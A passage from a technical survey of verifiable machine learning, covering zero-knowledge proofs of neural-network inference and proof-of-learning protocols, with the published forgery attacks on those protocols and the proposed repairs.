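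LogUp breaks down if the number of lookups reaches p. Modulo 7, seven lookups of the forbidden value 5 add 7/(Z − 5), which is zero, so they don't change the sum. Nobody could perform that many lookups when p is a 254-bit prime, but Solberg's p is much smaller. Running one sequence of 16,384 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter model in his proof takes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times p. He splits the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰ and keeps separate counts for each batch.

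A table also takes up rows in the circuit, however little the prover uses it. Chen and colleagues calculate that ReLU on a b-bit number takes b + 2 values in the circuit with bits and only two with a table, but the table has at least 2ᵇ rows. If a nearly full circuit of about a million rows needs one more 16-bit ReLU, the most efficient choice they describe is to compute the bits with the circuit's existing equations, which takes 32 more rows. That method would take 2²³ rows for 2¹⁸ ReLUs, and a table is probably more efficient in that case.

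### Softmax and normalization from tables

Softmax computes eˣ for each score x and divides by the sum of the results. A single table for it would need a row for every combination of scores, so Chen and colleagues break it into steps:

1. The prover supplies the largest score. To show that m is the larger of a and b, she proves that (m − a)(m − b) = 0, so m is one of them, and range-checks m − a and m − b, so neither is larger.
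2. She subtracts m from every score, which doesn't change the softmax but keeps the inputs in a small range, and looks up the exponentials in a table of rounded values.
3. She adds up the exponentials and divides each by the total, again with a quotient and a remainder.

For scores of 2, 0 and 1, the prover subtracts the largest score from each and looks up the exponentials in a table that stores them multiplied by 1,000. The results are 1,000, 135 and 368, which add up to 1,503. Dividing each by this total would give 1, 0 and 0 after rounding, so the prover multiplies each by another 1,000 before dividing and gets 665, 90 and 245, which stand for 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The divisor is secret here, so the designer can't fix the range of the remainder in advance, and the proof has to show that the remainder is at least zero and smaller than the divisor.

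Normalization layers divide the entries of a vector by their root mean square, which requires the inverse square root of the sum of squares Σ. Because Σ can be too large for a lookup table, Solberg writes it as 2²ᴱ·δ plus a remainder, with δ between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, and looks up only the inverse square root of δ. The square root of the other factor is 2ᴱ, which the next rescaling step accounts for. For Σ = 130,050, an honest prover divides by 4 and gets δ = 32,512. For small sums, she has to multiply instead, and a dishonest prover could exploit this because products wrap around modulo p, the size of the field. In Solberg's field, 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is p + 32,767, so the product becomes 32,767, an acceptable δ. Without another check, she could claim that the squares add up to about 2 and get the scale of the entries wrong by a factor of about 255. Solberg prevents this with one more lookup, which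 allows the multiplication only when Σ is below 2¹⁶.

Large inputs are a problem for exponentials too. Hao, Chen and colleagues, in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, point out that a table covering a whole 61-bit field would have about 2⁶¹ rows. They split each input into digits and look up each digit separately. In decimal, e⁻³⁷ is e⁻³⁰ times e⁻⁷, so two tables of ten rows replace one of a hundred. Their proof also has to show that the digits form a number below the field's modulus p. Otherwise the prover could use the digits of x + p, which is the same field element as x but has a different exponential. They report that proofs of nonlinear functions became 50 to 179 times faster. *TeleSparse* later shrank the tables by adjusting networks so that the inputs to these functions span a narrower range. Together with its other changes, this cut proving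 time by 46% and memory by 67%, while accuracy fell by about one percent.

### Convolutional networks, 2020 and 2021

The first systems to use these ideas were for image networks, which consist mostly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along the data and takes a dot product at every position. A direct circuit for a kernel of l weights and n data values has about l × n multiplications. *vCNN* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reduced the proving work to l + n by representing convolutions as products of polynomials. For example, convolving (1, 2, 3) with (4, 5) gives the coefficients of (1 + 2X + 3X²)(4 + 5X) = 4 + 13X + 22X² + 15X³, so a proof can check one polynomial product instead of six separate multiplications.

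Lee and colleagues report proofs 20 times faster on a small digit-recognition network and 18,000 times faster on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. A proof for VGG-16 would still take an estimated 31 hours. ZEN, a compiler that Boyuan Feng and colleagues published in 2021, produced circuits for another general-purpose SNARK. According to Kang and colleagues, the largest network in the ZEN paper took about five and a half hours to prove.

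*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) returned to sumcheck, using a version designed for convolutions. Proving took 88 seconds for VGG-16 on 32 × 32 pixel images. The proof was 341 kilobytes, about a thousand times larger than vCNN's, but verification took only 59 milliseconds. *zkRNN* (Zarinjouei, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. Its proofs stay at about 18 kilobytes for sequences of up to 256 steps.

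Mystique, an interactive system also from 2021, handled the mismatch between matrix products and nonlinear functions by computing the products in field arithmetic, converting the results to bits for functions such as ReLU, and converting them back. Hao and colleagues describe the conversions and the work on bits as the main overhead in such proofs, and they designed lookup tables to replace both.

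### ImageNet and general-purpose compilers, 2022 to 2024

Kang and colleagues believed they were the first to produce a zkSNARK for a network at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. They used halo2, an existing general-purpose proof system from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash. In halo2, the designer arranges the trace in a grid, writes polynomial equations that chosen rows must satisfy, and can require that values in a row appear in a table. Kang and colleagues wrote one equation for whole dot products, and combined rescaling, ReLU and the limit to 8 bits in a single table lookup. They also gave every layer the same divisor so all layers could use one table.

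Their largest network was a version of MobileNet v2, a design for mobile phones, which put the right label among its top five guesses 79% of the time. Proving the inference for one image took 41 minutes on a cloud server, and verifying the proof took ten seconds. These times exclude the commitment that ties the proof to a particular set of weights. Hashing the weights inside the circuit would take about as much computation as proving the inference.

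They also estimate that zkCNN would need at least 1,597 seconds for the smallest MobileNet, about ten times the 163 seconds their own system took. That estimate is doubtful, because zkCNN took 88 seconds on VGG-16, which requires slightly more arithmetic than even the full-size MobileNet. Part of the difference may be due to a type of convolution that MobileNet uses and zkCNN didn't support.

Kang and colleagues suggest that customers could save money by demanding proofs for only a random sample of predictions, after the provider has returned them all. If 366 proofs all verify, the customer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the predictions are false, however many there are in total. For the smallest MobileNet, those proofs would cost about $61. That is 4% of the $1,500 that Google's commercial service charged at the time to label a million images, though Google's model would surely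 be more expensive to prove.

By then it was still unclear which proof system to use, because published results covered different networks, ran on different hardware and proved different things. Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), at the start-up Modulus Labs, tried to settle the question in *The Cost of Intelligence*. They built the same series of simple networks in six systems, including Groth16, halo2, Plonky2 and zkCNN, and compared how proving time and memory grew with the networks' width and depth. They called for a prover designed specifically for machine learning.

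Other developers concentrated on making existing proof systems easier to use. According to Solberg, ezkl (2023) turns trained models into halo2 circuits and optimizes their layout. ZKML does the same for models in the TensorFlow format. It offers several ways to express each operation, simulates many possible circuit layouts, and picks the one with the lowest estimated proving time. Having several ways to express each operation matters most. With only one way to build each layer, proving a recommendation model took 860 seconds instead of 34. ZKML can also verify matrix products inside the circuit with Freivalds' check, using a random vector that the prover learns only after committing to the matrices.

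| System | Network | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vCNN, Lee and colleagues | VGG-16 | 31 hours (estimate) | 20 s | 0.34 kB |
| zkCNN, Liu and colleagues | VGG-16 | 88 s | 59 ms | 341 kB |
| Kang and colleagues | MobileNet v2, smallest | 163 s | 0.74 s | 6.5 kB |
| Kang and colleagues | MobileNet v2, largest tested | 2,458 s | 10.3 s | 6.0 kB |
| ZKML, Chen and colleagues | VGG-16 | 584 s | 16 ms | 12.1 kB |
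| ZKML, Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 53 s | 12 ms | 15.3 kB |
| ZKML, Chen and colleagues | MobileNet v2, full size | 1,226 s | 18 ms | 17.7 kB |

Chen and colleagues report that ZKML produces proofs faster than zkCNN at the same accuracy, but they ran ZKML on ResNet-18 and compared it with zkCNN on VGG-16. ResNet-18 is a newer design that classifies the same images slightly better with far fewer weights. On VGG-16, ZKML took more than six times as long as zkCNN. The speedup is still useful to someone who can choose the network, but a company with a model already in service usually can't.

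ZKML's fast verification comes largely from its commitment scheme. Its verifier takes 18 milliseconds for MobileNet, compared with 3.3 seconds under the kind of scheme that Kang and colleagues used. The faster scheme requires a one-time setup in which participants generate secret random numbers and must then destroy them. Chen and colleagues relied on an existing setup with more than 75 participants. Integer arithmetic changed the accuracy of the three image classifiers they tested by at most 0.01 percentage points.

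ZKML also worked on models other than image classifiers, including the model that ranks posts on Twitter (six minutes per proof), a small image generator (an hour) and a compressed version of the language model GPT-2 (also an hour). This version of GPT-2, with 81 million weights, was the largest model that Chen and colleagues could prove with a terabyte of memory. They count 189 million arithmetic operations, which suggests that the hour of proving covered only about one token. The paper gives 18.7 seconds for verifying the GPT-2 proof, but the unit is probably a misprint for milliseconds, since the other seven models all took under a tenth of a second. Inputs must have a fixed length, and the customer learns the model's architecture but not its weights.

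## Proof-of-learning: checking training by replaying checkpoints, 2021

Proving a single inference was already slow, and training a model requires millions of forward passes as well as gradient computations. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained image networks by going through 50,000 pictures 200 times, or about 10 million forward passes. At the 88 seconds per prediction that Liu and colleagues reported for VGG-16, proving the forward passes alone would take about 28 years.

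Jia and colleagues avoided circuits. They noted that earlier systems verified only inference and required changes to the algorithm, and they wanted a method that required developers to change only what the training program saves. The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it, and most training programs already save checkpoints, so a verifier can start from any of them and repeat a short stretch of training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several members of the original team, acknowledge that the method gave up rigorous security guarantees in order to scale. VeriML, also from 2021, still uses cryptographic proofs, but only for some iterations. The trainer commits to every iteration and proves a random sample of them, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026).

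Jia and colleagues intended proof-of-learning to let the owner of a stolen model show that she trained it, and to let a company that spreads training over other people's computers check that those computers did the work. In an ownership dispute, the verifier would be a legal body that both sides trust. The verifier sees the checkpoints and at least some of the training data, so the proof is not zero-knowledge.

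### The protocol

While training, the prover logs:

- the initial weights, and a checkpoint after every k steps
- the order in which she used the training examples
- a hash of the examples in each batch
- the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the choice of architecture, loss function and optimizer.

She encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, signs it and publishes the result with a timestamp. Nobody else can then copy the log and claim to have published it first. If her data is private, she can withhold it until there is a dispute. The hashes prevent her from making up examples then to fit a false log.

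The verifier then does the following:

1. He tests whether the initial weights look random.
2. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), he computes the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and selects the Q largest updates.
3. For each of these, he loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the data against the hashes and runs the k training steps himself.
4. He measures the distance between his weights and the later checkpoint. If it exceeds a threshold δ for any segment, he rejects the log.

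The distance can be Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences between weights. In the single-weight model from the first section, the first training step moved the weight from 1 to 1.8. A second step on the same example moves it to 2.28. With k = 2, the prover logs 1 and 2.28. If the verifier's hardware rounds slightly differently and he gets 2.2801, he accepts at δ = 0.01. If the prover had logged 2.5, the two values would differ by about 0.22 and he would reject.

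The threshold δ has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than d_ref, the distance between two models trained independently with the same architecture and data. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few training updates as a possible value. In a blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), they say that in practice they set δ to about one hundredth of d_ref.

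### Testing the starting point

Without the first check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. Developers usually draw initial weights from one of a few standard distributions, so the verifier can apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. The test compares the share of weights below each value with the share that the claimed distribution predicts, and finds the largest gap.

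The test is very sensitive to training. In the experiments, at least one layer failed it after an average of seven training steps in the smaller network and after one step in the larger network. Both networks were still little better than guessing at that point.

Many developers start from somebody else's trained model, whose weights would fail the test. The prover must then supply an earlier proof-of-learning for the starting model, which may depend on a still earlier one. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each honest proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 60% of the time.

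### Why the verifier picks the largest updates

Suppose a thief briefly trains a new network from a random start, then jumps to the stolen weights and fine-tunes them for an epoch. Every step in her log is genuine except the jump. Jia and colleagues built logs like this and found that the jump was about as large as d_ref and much larger than any genuine update. Replaying the largest step in each epoch therefore catches it. Their runs had 200 epochs of 390 steps, so the verifier replays 200 of 78,000 steps. Replaying 200 randomly chosen steps would catch the jump with probability only 1/390.

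Random choice, as in Song's system, works better when much of the log is false. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses random picks for this purpose and draws them only after the trainer has committed to her checkpoints.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that picking the largest updates also has a weakness. A thief who knows Q can raise the learning rate to make Q genuine but enormous updates in every epoch, and the verifier will check only those. They suggest increasing Q, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy during training, since enormous updates would probably reduce accuracy.

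### What replay costs

Suppose training takes 100 epochs of 500 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, so each epoch has ten segments. With Q = 1, the verifier replays one segment per epoch, or 5,000 of the 50,000 steps, which is a tenth of the training. In general, the verifier repeats a fraction Qk/S of the work, where k is the number of steps between checkpoints and S is the number of steps per epoch. This takes much less computation than a circuit-based proof, but a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money, and the verifier needs suitable hardware.

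The prover in this example has to store 1,000 checkpoints, which take up about two terabytes for a model with a billion 16-bit weights. Saving a checkpoint after every step would reduce the replay to 100 steps but require 50,000 checkpoints, or 100 terabytes.

Jia and colleagues point out that many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, and that the protocol can use these without extra storage. But each epoch then has only one segment, so even with Q = 1 the verifier must repeat the entire training run. Reducing the verifier's work requires saving checkpoints more often, which takes more storage.

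Over many epochs, the verifier can also see nearly all of the training data. Jia and colleagues calculate that the expected share of the examples he needs is 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ over E epochs, if every example is equally likely to come up. In the example above, he replays a tenth of each epoch, so over 100 epochs he should see more than 99.99% of the training set. They suggest that the two sides could avoid this by using multi-party computation (a way of computing jointly on data that stays secret), though this would add overhead.

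### The experiments

Jia and colleagues tested the protocol on two image classifiers, a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. These datasets contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, respectively. The researchers replayed the training with the same initial weights, data order and settings, and divided the largest replay error by d_ref. The table shows the results from *Proof-of-Learning* for Euclidean distance.

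| | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between independent runs (d_ref) | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Error after replaying one step | 0.001 of d_ref | 0.002 of d_ref |
| Error after replaying the whole run | 0.955 of d_ref | 0.815 of d_ref |
| Whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 of d_ref | 0.816 of d_ref |

An honest replay of the whole run ends almost as far from the original model as an unrelated model would be, because tiny differences in GPU arithmetic and low-level software build up over 78,000 steps. Switching on deterministic operations in PyTorch, a standard training library, reduced the replay error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50. It also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

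Honest single steps are easy to tell apart from forgeries, at least on these two networks. Longer segments are harder because δ must exceed the error of an honest replay, and a larger δ makes forgery easier. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error was still well below d_ref, and for ResNet-20 it was lower than the error over the whole run with deterministic operations.

ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, saving a checkpoint after every step takes about 42 gigabytes in total, and saving one per epoch takes about 108 megabytes. Jia and colleagues calculated the verifier's workload from the number of steps it must replay and did not report timings. These networks were small even in 2021, and the experiments provide little evidence about how the error behaves in a large language model that trains on thousands of chips.

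### Four kinds of spoof

The protocol's security depends on what a thief can do. Jia and colleagues assume that she has the final weights, the architecture and the hyperparameters. She also has the training data and may alter it. She lacks the owner's log and the random choices behind it, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. A spoof succeeds if it passes verification and costs her less than honest training would. They consider four kinds:

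- *Retraining-based*: she recreates the owner's log exactly.
- *Stochastic*: she produces a different log that is valid and ends at the same weights.
- *Structurally correct*: her log contains invalid steps but passes verification anyway, like the one with the jump.
- *Distillation-based*: she produces a valid log for a modified model that performs as well as the stolen one.

Fine-tuning a stolen model or pruning it (removing some of its weights) produces a modified model with little compute, but the log would start from the stolen weights and fail the initialization test.

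The thief could also train from a random start while adding a penalty to the loss function for being far from the stolen weights. The verifier would reject a log with such a penalty, because an honest trainer could not have known the final weights before training ended. Jia and colleagues also argued that the thief could not hide the penalty's effect in the training data. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so the thief can't use its gradient to work out how to change the data, and searching without gradients took far more computation than training.

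### What Jia and colleagues proved

Their security case rests mainly on two claims. One is that the error in replaying a short segment is small and bounded. They model a training step as

W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L(W_t) + z_t,

where z_t is random noise from the hardware and software. If the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution, the entropy of the whole sequence grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the noise contributed 10 bits per step, a run of 78,000 steps would have 780,000 bits of entropy, or roughly 2⁷⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible paths. A thief has practically no chance of recreating one particular path.

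This theorem holds under those assumptions about the noise. But it concerns the number of possible training paths and doesn't limit how far apart they are, which is what the verifier measures. The evidence that an honest replay stays within δ comes from the measurements on the two networks.

The other claim is that reversing training costs at least as much as training. To work backwards from the stolen weights W_t, the thief must find earlier weights that satisfy

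W_{t−1} − η∇L(W_{t−1}) = W_t.

With a single weight, she can do this by algebra. For W_t = 1.8 in the earlier example, the equation is 0.6θ + 1.2 = 1.8, so θ = 1, which is where training started. For a deep network, nobody knows a formula, so she has to guess a solution and improve it numerically. To check each guess, she has to compute the gradient at that point, which takes as much work as a training step.

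In tests on a small digit-recognition network, reversing training took at least ten times as many gradient computations as training itself. Taking larger backward steps to save computation quickly made the error too large. When Jia and colleagues reversed 50 steps of the two ResNets, the replay errors were 0.048 and 0.016 times d_ref, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest steps. The weights they arrived at by reversing also failed the initialization test.

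They therefore conjectured that reversing training by numerical root-finding always takes at least as much computation as training, and said they knew of no way to prove it. They did prove, under the same model of the noise, that the reversed process has at least as much entropy as training. But high entropy alone doesn't mean that a forgery takes a lot of computation, since the thief needs only one path that passes verification.

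Even a proof of the conjecture would not have shown the protocol to be sound, because the conjecture covers only one method of forging a log, and soundness requires every method to take a lot of computation. The conjecture also compares computation per step, so a thief who could get a much shorter log through verification might use more computation on each step and still use less overall. The abstract's claim that the analyses and experiments "show" that a forger must do at least as much work as gradient descent is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported forgeries that took less computation than training and relied on altering the training data.

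## The attacks on proof-of-learning and the attempted repairs, 2021 to 2026

Jia and colleagues had expected a thief to start from random weights and steer training towards the stolen model. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the forger instead writes down the checkpoints first, with little or no training, and then looks for data that makes the verifier's replay match them.

### Altering the data to fit the checkpoints

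In the simplest version, Attack I, the forger trains a new network honestly for a while. She then adjusts the pixels in one batch of pictures until a single training step on that batch changes the network's weights to the stolen ones. Researchers use the same technique to make adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

Attack I failed. After using about as much computing time as honest training, it had a replay error of 0.28 of d_ref (the distance between independently trained models) on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.03 and 0.33 for honest logs. Fang and colleagues couldn't get the attack to converge either. They point out that a CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000, so a picture can produce only a tiny share of the possible updates. This can't fully explain the failure, because a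 batch of 128 pictures has about 393,000 numbers.

Attack II asks much less of the data:

1. The forger draws initial weights from the usual random distribution and rearranges them to resemble the stolen model. The largest draw goes where the stolen model has its largest weight, and so on down. If the stolen weights are (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) and she draws 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5, she starts from (0.5, −0.3, 0.1). The verifier's test of the starting weights compares distributions and ignores positions, so she passes.
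2. She places checkpoints at equal intervals on the straight line from there to the stolen weights, with neighbours less than the threshold δ apart.
3. She adjusts the pictures until the gradient on them is almost zero.

With the adjusted images, the verifier's replay hardly moves from the earlier checkpoint, and the verifier accepts because the next checkpoint is less than δ away. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of adjustment cut the squared norm of the gradient from 61 to 0.12, and the changes to the images were invisible to the eye.

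Attack III saves computation by adjusting all k batches between two checkpoints together. The verifier still replays them one by one, and his weights drift slightly during the replay. Zhang and colleagues prove that this adds an error of at most η²αβ(k − 1)(k − 2)/2, where η is the learning rate and α and β bound the first and second derivatives of the loss. The forger has to leave room for that error within δ, which limits how many batches she can combine.

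### What these forgeries cost

Honest training on either CIFAR dataset took 78,000 steps, with one gradient computation each. Attack II takes 31 gradient computations per forged step by the attackers' count, so the forged log must have fewer than about 2,516 steps to require less computation than honest training. If the log is too short, though, the checkpoints end up too far apart. The table gives the log lengths at which the forgery took less time than honest training and had a smaller replay error than an honest log.

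| Dataset and network | Honest steps | Attack II | Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet categories, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

These ranges come from averages over five runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no success rate. At the shortest workable lengths, Attack II needs about 40% as many gradient computations as honest training on CIFAR-10 and 52% as many on CIFAR-100. In theory, Attack III should be up to k times more efficient than Attack II, but 100 batches didn't fit in the GPU's memory at once. Both attacks also worked when the forger and the owner used different halves of CIFAR-10, so a verifier who compared the two datasets wouldn't find that one was a doctored copy of the other.

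Fang and colleagues doubt the attackers' figures for how much computation a forgery takes. Each adjustment requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the pictures, and when they timed the attackers' released code, this took more than 20 times as long as computing the gradient itself. They estimate that one round of adjustment takes as much computation as 43 forward passes. Ten rounds would then take about 430, compared with 3 for an honest training step, and a forgery of 1,000 steps would take nearly twice as much computation as honest training. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the timings in the original paper, although differences in hardware or code might explain the discrepancy.

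Fang and colleagues also object to the attackers' settings. The attackers used segments of k = 100 steps, which need a large tolerance δ, but the verifier should choose k. Shorter segments allow a smaller δ, and the forger then needs gradients much closer to zero. This is difficult, partly because software adds small constants for numerical stability, which can keep the loss above zero even when the prediction is perfect. When Fang and colleagues made k and δ ten times smaller on CIFAR-100, Attack II no longer converged. A verifier could therefore defeat it by requiring more frequent checkpoints, though the prover would have to store more data.

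### Forgeries with almost no computation

More frequent checkpoints don't stop the infinitesimal update attack, which Fang and colleagues devised themselves. It also places checkpoints along a line to the stolen weights, but it doesn't alter the training data. Instead, the forger states a learning rate so small that replaying the training barely changes the weights.

In the single-weight model from the first section, training moved the weight from 1 to 2.28, and the verifier used δ = 0.01. A thief who has the final weight can log 257 checkpoints from 1 to 2.28, each 0.005 from the next, and claim a learning rate of one billionth. The gradient at 1 is −16, so the verifier's first step gives 1.000000016, while the logged value is 1.005. The difference is just under 0.005, which is within δ, so the verifier accepts this segment and all the others.

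Computing a checkpoint this way takes at most as much compute as one forward pass, while an honest segment of 100 steps takes as much as about 300. In tests on both CIFAR datasets, the verifier replayed every segment with the threshold δ set to 0.008 of d_ref, and the replay errors stayed far below it. The verifier could reject absurdly small learning rates, but honest trainers often reduce theirs towards the end of a run, so the verifier would need a rule for how small is too small.

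A second forgery, the blindfold top-Q attack, exploits the verifier's practice of replaying only the Q largest updates per epoch, a weakness Jia and colleagues had noticed. Fang and colleagues forged a log for Q = 5 by taking five real training steps per epoch at a high learning rate and interpolating the rest, keeping the interpolated updates smaller than the real ones. The verifier found nothing wrong as long as it checked five updates or fewer. With a checkpoint after every step and 390 steps per epoch, the forgery takes about 1.04 forward passes per step, roughly a third of the computation of honest training.

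All of these logs contain steps that training would not have produced. Fang and colleagues also tried to reach the stolen weights through genuine steps with less computation than training, and couldn't. They tested two starting points for a forger, a fresh model and one already trained for 200 epochs. From each, they took a separate training step on every picture in the training set, and every step moved the model further from the stolen weights. The update from a batch is the average of the updates from its pictures, so reordering the data seems unable to bring the weights closer from those points. Synthetic data didn't work either, because lowering the training loss tended to increase the distance to the stolen model. A doctored optimizer brought the weights steadily closer, but they were still far away after 200 epochs.

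The attacks matter for disputes over training data as well as stolen models. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that two accepted logs for the same weights, with different data, would imply that the model both was and was not trained on some examples. A developer accused of using somebody's data could then produce a log that leaves it out.

### Why the tolerance leaves room

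At every checkpoint, a forger can use the tolerance meant for honest replay errors. For ResNet-20, an honest single-step replay has an error of about 0.001 of d_ref, so δ can't be smaller than that. If the forger's starting weights are d_ref away from the stolen ones, slightly more than 1,000 checkpoints are enough to cover the distance at that δ. An honest log with a checkpoint at every step has 78,000. Lowering a fixed threshold as far as the hardware noise permits therefore only makes the forged log somewhat longer.

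The prover's freedom to choose the data is the other obvious suspect, but it matters less than the first attacks suggested.

| Forgery | Uses the tolerance | Needs altered data | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack I | Only at the final step | Yes | An optimization that never converged |
| Attacks II and III | At every checkpoint | Yes | A large enough k and δ |
| Infinitesimal updates | At every checkpoint | No | The prover's choice of learning rate |
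| Blindfold top-Q | No | No | A verifier who skips most updates |

The forgery that takes the least effort works with any data, including the owner's original pictures. It requires control over some part of the training recipe that can bring the replay to a halt, and the learning rate is easier to manipulate than thousands of pictures. The blindfold attack instead works because nobody replays its false steps, so they could pass even if they would fail a replay by a wide margin.

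### What a security proof would need

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove that any version of proof-of-learning is secure, because doing so would require answering open questions about how deep networks learn.

The right threshold depends on how the noise behaves. Under mild conditions on the distribution of honest updates, there is provably a smallest threshold that achieves any desired acceptance rate for them, say 99%. To find it, the verifier must know that distribution, which depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights. If he also wants to limit how many forged updates he accepts, that sets a largest permissible threshold. If the largest is below the smallest, no threshold meets both requirements.

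To validate a whole log by checking only a few steps, the verifier must choose a subset that is certain to include an invalid step whenever the log contains one. The blindfold attack shows that choosing updates by size alone can't guarantee this, and no better rule is known.

The hardest question is whether knowing the final weights reduces the computation needed to find a genuine training path to them. The question is easy for a simple model with a single best set of weights, because anyone who trains it to convergence reaches those weights. Training a deep network can end at many different sets of weights, and the failed experiments with reordered and synthetic data are only weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

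This argument is convincing for schemes that accept approximate replays of selected steps, but it doesn't fully apply to every way of checking training. Zhang and colleagues suggested a SNARK for the whole run, which would remove the noise and check every step, though they expected the overhead to be overwhelming. Even a SNARK wouldn't rule out a path that took little computation but consisted entirely of genuine steps, since such a path would satisfy any verifier.

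### Thresholds, random checks and committed data

As a repair, Zhang and colleagues considered making the threshold δ larger early in training and smaller later, when honest replay errors shrink. But they noted that a forger could respond by placing later checkpoints closer together.

Fang and colleagues tie the threshold to the size of the update instead. Let g be the update in the log and g′ the one the verifier gets. He accepts only if

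‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

With α = 1, the two updates must point within 60 degrees of each other. In the single-weight forgery, g is 0.005 and g′ is 0.000000016, so the difference between them is far larger than g′ and the rule rejects the forgery. An honest trainer with a low learning rate should still pass, since g and g′ shrink together. In their tests, the rule rejected both Attack II and the infinitesimal updates, and it accepted honest runs with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual.

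They overstate this rule's strength by saying it stops all known attacks. It can't catch the false steps in a blindfold forgery unless the verifier replays them. It also tolerates large errors when the updates are large. In the earlier example, the prover logged a move from 1 to 2.5 and the verifier got 2.28. The fixed threshold of 0.01 rejects that, but the new rule accepts it because the difference of 0.22 is well below the smaller update of 1.28. A sensible verifier would apply both rules, although nobody has shown that the combination is secure.

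Random checks, like those in SciCheck, help against the blindfold attack. If only five of an epoch's 390 steps are genuine, a randomly chosen step has a 1.3% chance of being genuine. But random checks would probably miss a single false jump, and they don't catch infinitesimal updates, because every step in such a log passes.

Committing to the data has a similarly limited effect. Fang and colleagues argue that the prover should submit hashes of all her training data in advance and show the data itself only to the verifier, over a secure channel. A forger who relies on altered pictures then has to make all of them before submitting her log, instead of only those for the segments the verifier picks, so Attacks II and III take more computation. The commitment doesn't hinder someone making an infinitesimal forgery, since she can commit to any data she likes. The protocol's timestamps are more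 useful in an ownership dispute, but they don't help a verifier check whether a single developer's account of its training is true.

### Judging a log by the data it implies

Three years later, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) stated in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had yet fixed the basic weakness in schemes based on retraining. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed robustness to forgers and scaling to large models as unsolved.

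Chang and colleagues also broke a newer kind of scheme, which ignores the data and checks only whether the checkpoints have the statistical properties of real training. They reused the penalty for distance from the stolen weights, which Jia and colleagues had expected a verifier to reject. But the verifier may have no practical way to find the penalty if the prover submits the training code as an executable program.

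Their repair uses trajectory matching. The verifier takes a stretch of the log and adjusts synthetic data until training on it from the first checkpoint ends near the last. He then trains new networks on this synthetic data and measures their accuracy on real test examples. Because a genuine log carries information about the real data, these networks should be more accurate than networks trained on synthetic data recovered from a forged log. Chang and colleagues report that this identified the true owner against the forgeries that had broken earlier schemes, and that it worked better with larger models and more complex datasets.

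The prover doesn't have to disclose her data, which is a considerable advantage. However, the verifier compares rival claimants and picks the one whose log gives the highest accuracy. This suits a court with two parties before it, but a regulator with only one developer's log would have no standard for accepting or rejecting it. The security analysis also assumes that finding data to produce a chosen update always takes more computation than a training step, which is close to what it would need to prove.

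### Paying provers to be honest

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make cheating unprofitable rather than catch every cheat. Their scheme is for a blockchain that pays people to train models. The task specifies the data, the learning rate and the other settings, and the system issues a random seed that fixes the order of the batches. The prover publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training. The verifier picks some stages at random, asks for the weights before and after each one, replays the training and requires an exact match.

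Suppose honest training costs M, the reward is 2M, and a prover does a fraction ρ of the stages honestly and fakes the rest at no cost. With a single random check and no competitors, she passes with probability ρ, so her expected profit is 2ρM − ρM = ρM. This is highest when she does all the work, so the system doesn't need a fine to deter cheating. With ten checks, a prover who skips a tenth of the stages passes only about 35% of the time and loses 0.2M on average.

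If nobody cheats, a verifier earns the most by approving everything without checking, which then lets provers cheat. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by having the prover train some stages with one of two alternative seeds. Verifiers earn a reward for each such stage they find, and must say which seed the prover used. A verifier who guesses is wrong half the time and pays a penalty. Several verifiers check the same stages, and the system compares their reports.

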